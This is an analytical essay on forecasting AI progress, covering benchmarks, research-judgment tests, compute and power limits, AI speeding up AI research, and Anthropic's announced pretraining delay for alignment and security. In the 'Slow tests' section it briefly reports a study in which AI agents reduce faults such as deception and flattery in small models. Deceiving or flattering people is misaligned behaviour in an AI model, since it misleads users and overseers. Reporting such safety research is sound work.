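AI has most clearly beaten forecasts about tests with right answers. Researchers build these tests from questions they can grade, forecasters choose tests with published scores, and companies train their models on similar questions. Sarma and colleagues add that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores, and that some test questions have leaked into training data. The record is therefore strongest for work that is easiest for AI to learn, and it offers little evidence about work such as choosing a research direction.

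The beaten forecasts also reflect a smaller number of surprises. Training models to reason, which took off after 2024, probably explains much of the progress on FrontierMath, the olympiad, the coding contests and the Millennium problems. Missing that one change would have made a forecaster too slow on all of them, while a forecaster who foresaw it would have looked very accurate without having shown any skill at predicting the next change.

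Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the only forecasts of it that can be judged so far are those that failed, such as Simon's. The researchers' forecast of 2047 might prove too early or too late. Progress in mathematics was 15 times faster than they expected, but that doesn't settle which, because a system can prove theorems without being able to run a hospital ward.

The date of one AI forecast is near. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term precisely enough to check the forecast, and its author put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

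## Which causes of delay carry over to AI

AI has mostly beaten forecasts about test scores and missed forecasts about jobs, so the causes of delay probably don't affect every milestone equally. For example, cautious hospitals can delay the wide use of AI in medicine, but a company that builds a superhuman AI researcher can put it to work the same day, without waiting for other institutions to adopt it.

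### Unsettled science

AI developers have a formula for a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, but no theory for predicting which abilities the model will have at a given loss. They find those out by training and testing it. ITER's designers, by contrast, had a formula for confinement time, the quantity they needed to know.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in its own forecasts. It used to date the automated coder by choosing the time horizon that one would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it is unclear which time horizon that is, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they estimate how fast the excess over 1 doubles. If uplift is now 3, two doublings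 of the excess take it to:

1 + (3 − 1) × 2² = 9

Uplift is a closer measure of the milestone than time horizon is, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift an automated coder would give.

Forecasters can do without a theory if the trend is steady. Moore's law continued even while specialists backed the wrong methods, and AI progress continued after 2024 through a new method, reinforcement learning. AI companies also release new models every few months, so forecasters can soon tell when an extrapolation is wrong. Fusion forecasts take longer to check because researchers have had to wait decades for their next large machine.

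When the science is not yet known, a forecast date can turn out too early or too late, as happened with the National Ignition Facility. In AI, the latest surprise was that progress was faster than expected. Mowshowitz notes that even METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

### Slow tests

Fast testing is AI's clearest advantage over fusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. One chip could complete 48 such training runs a day. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the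 researchers' ideas didn't help.

All this depends on having a score to check. A hospital that wants to know whether a system saves lives has to use it on patients and wait. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. They argue that in safety-critical work, use lags decades behind invention.

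Workplace trials can also take so long that the technology changes before they finish. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. METR then began a second trial to see whether this had changed. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the second trial did not produce reliable results, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a comparison. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful, but it is weak evidence of how useful, because the first trial had shown that programmers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

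Long tasks are expensive to test even when the answers are easy to grade, because METR has to pay someone for a month of work to confirm that a task takes a person a month.

### Reliability in work that is hard to check

Karpathy's nines of reliability matter less in programming than in driving, because a programmer can throw away code that fails its tests. There is no such test for choosing what to research, and a poor choice can waste months.

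Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this kind of judgment. They had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored, discussed and scored again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly that one was better. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, a guesser's score varies a good deal:

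standard error = 50 ÷ √92 ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Fable 5 therefore scored about two standard errors above chance and more than three below the researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored close to chance. A small drop could be bad luck, so the rerun doesn't prove that newer models have worse judgment. But if this ability were improving as fast as time horizons are growing, the newer models should have done clearly better.

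The verdicts in TASTE are researchers' opinions, and a model that disagrees with them might be right. Zhong, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in *IdeaTaste* (2026) by comparing models' proposals with researchers' later work. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, then checked more than 90,000 proposals against papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test is biased too, since it would count a good idea that nobody else had as a miss.

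Models do better once somebody has chosen the question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Such models could still do most of the work in a laboratory while people decided what to work on.

### Chips, power and buildings

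Developers can copy AI software for almost nothing, but the computers that train and run it take years to plan. Every leading-edge AI chip depends on lithography machines from one company, ASML. In 2024 a design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips by about three months. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a contractor was late finishing a data centre.

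The effect of a late data centre on AI progress is easy to estimate roughly. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, being three months behind means having less by a factor of:

4.5^(3/12) ≈ 1.46

With the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found, time horizons would then be shorter by a factor of:

1.46^0.454 ≈ 1.19, or a quarter of a doubling

At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about one month if algorithms keep improving at the usual pace. If researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments, the delay could be the full three months. Either delay is tiny compared with those in fusion, and only a lasting slowdown in computation would add years.

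Electricity supply is the most likely cause of a lasting slowdown. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said that connecting a large new data centre could take up to seven years. A company that applied in 2026 might wait until 2033. Forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on data centres that companies have already built or begun, so connection delays matter far more for later dates.

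AI companies have so far found ways around many of these limits because they can pay more than other buyers. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. When memory chips ran short, the manufacturer Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling them under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply larger and faster-growing customers. A shortage can therefore delay other products before it delays AI. But until new factories are built, paying more only lets AI companies take supply from other buyers, so this advantage shrinks as AI's share of the supply grows.

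### Money and motives

Like fusion start-ups, AI companies have reasons to announce early dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. All three companies need investors, customers and talented staff, who might go elsewhere if AGI looked distant.

In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so this claim is more credible than a remark in an interview, though it could also help sell the shares.

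Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. METR's study of Anthropic came fairly close to this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

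Biased forecasters don't necessarily delay the technology, and the shortage of money that fusion researchers complain about has no close equivalent in AI. A fusion company can't sell electricity until its plant works, whereas AI companies sell every model on the way to AGI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. That looks like acceleration, but OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When the two are the same size, their combined growth is:

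(3.5 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6.75

The total's growth can therefore speed up because Anthropic's share is rising, even if neither company grows faster. This effect fades once Anthropic dominates the total.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and nothing in the earlier cases is closely comparable. A tokamak can't design a better tokamak, and a self-driving taxi can't improve its own software. Chipmakers use computers to design chips, but AI could do a much larger share of the research.

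The main measurement is METR's 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the jump. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If 1.4 is right and AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, then:

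speed due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.4 − 1) ≈ 1.3 times the old pace

This is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. It is therefore surprising only if one trusts Anthropic's own series of scores. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

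Cotra argues that even a doubling of overall progress means an enormous speed-up for researchers. Suppose growth in computation provides half of progress and better algorithms the other half. If computation keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so their own speed is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithms goes with the square root of each, and tripling it by labour alone requires:

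3² = 9 times as much labour

Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12, which seems to agree with Cotra's estimate, but the METR trial is a reason not to rely on workers' impressions.

Dates get much closer if the speed-up compounds. Suppose AI now makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace in six months, and each further year's worth takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took. However many years' worth follow, the total time never exceeds:

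6 ÷ (1 − r) months

If r is 0.5, unlimited progress fits into 12 months. That is absurd as a literal prediction, but it shows why simple extrapolations give such early dates. If r is 0.9, it takes five years. If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI improves, r is 1 and progress continues at the faster pace without accelerating further. Nobody has measured r, and a single comparison between two periods isn't enough to measure it.

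Those who expect a slower course reply that experiments will become the limit. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that a faster team can write and debug its tests in hours instead of days, but still needs computers, power and clean data to run them. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument rests on a formula from Greenblatt:

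pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would buy more computation for them to use, so AI would deserve less than half the credit for the acceleration. This follows roughly from the formula. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli means computation for experiments. The argument's weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra computation from Anthropic's incentives.

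The formula does not support a hard limit, though. With no extra computation at all, a hundredfold increase in labour would still speed up software progress by:

100^0.55 ≈ 12.6 times

Experiments would stop progress only if extra labour became nearly useless beyond some point. O'Shei's argument suggests this might happen, but it doesn't include an estimate of where that point is.

Better judgment could also make each experiment more informative. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models design experiments on eight fixed research problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code. It measured how much computation each model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The leading model, Opus 5.5, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of their cost. For the best models, this ratio has doubled about every three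 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both results can be true because, when extra experiments add little to a score, matching even a slightly better score takes much more computation. Each run had at most 40 hours on an H100 chip, so the result provides little evidence about experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which are the ones most likely to delay a leading company.

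*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

### Deliberate delay

Regulators and accidents delayed ITER, Apollo and Cruise, but none of the three slowed down for fear of succeeding too soon. Amodei announced in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had slowed down for that reason, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its security against theft. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

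In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model estimates that a company's six-week postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The same model failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic, so its exact estimate is unreliable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is talking about a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can lose its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears.

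Rules that apply to every new model have more effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
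|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

If governments imposed a long pause, the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates would go untested. Anthropic's six weeks would be a poor excuse for missing them, since the group itself estimates the effect at a few days.

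### How quickly people will use it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They think trial times could change, and want to study how institutions could make testing quicker.

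They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This fits the evidence on choosing research questions, but it applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes to happen inside AI companies first. The superhuman AI researcher it forecasts needs only one user, the company that built it, which would have strong reason to adopt it at once. The pace of organisational change elsewhere would hardly affect when that happens. If the group is right that such a system would quickly lead to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, other organisations would face a far more capable technology than the one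 they are slowly adopting now.

Much of this dispute is therefore about different milestones. Waymo's city-by-city expansion supports Kapoor and colleagues on wide use, but it isn't evidence of how soon AI will be able to do AI research. The two sides do disagree about what would happen after that. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the belief, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. This belief can't be tested yet because no superintelligence exists, but even a very capable system might have to wait five years to learn whether a patient survives that long.

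### Different readings of history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes like this one come less from technical facts than from beliefs about history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts can be useful.

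The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology grows exponentially, steadily or towards a plateau. Fisher and Severini hold that nobody can settle these questions scientifically. Each side has made bad extrapolations about the third. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams projected from the growth of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, who favours curves that level off, fitted one to internet use and expected usage to settle at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

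The categories only partly fit the current dispute. The AI Futures Project attaches probabilities to its dates, which makes its members weak transformationalists. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will be transformative but disagree about the speed, so they don't clearly belong to either camp. Facts alone may not explain the divide. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

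Fisher and Severini wrote before anyone had measured AI's effect on AI research from inside a leading company. Their evidence for a slowdown includes a 2020 study which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years as ideas became harder to find. Researchers can measure whether AI can add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, at least for AI research, and Anthropic already holds some of the data.

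Beliefs about the future can also change it. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think transformative AI is coming feel pressure to build it first, which brings it closer. In his essay, Amodei has the opposite reaction. He thinks this period is so dangerous that he wants the whole industry to slow down.
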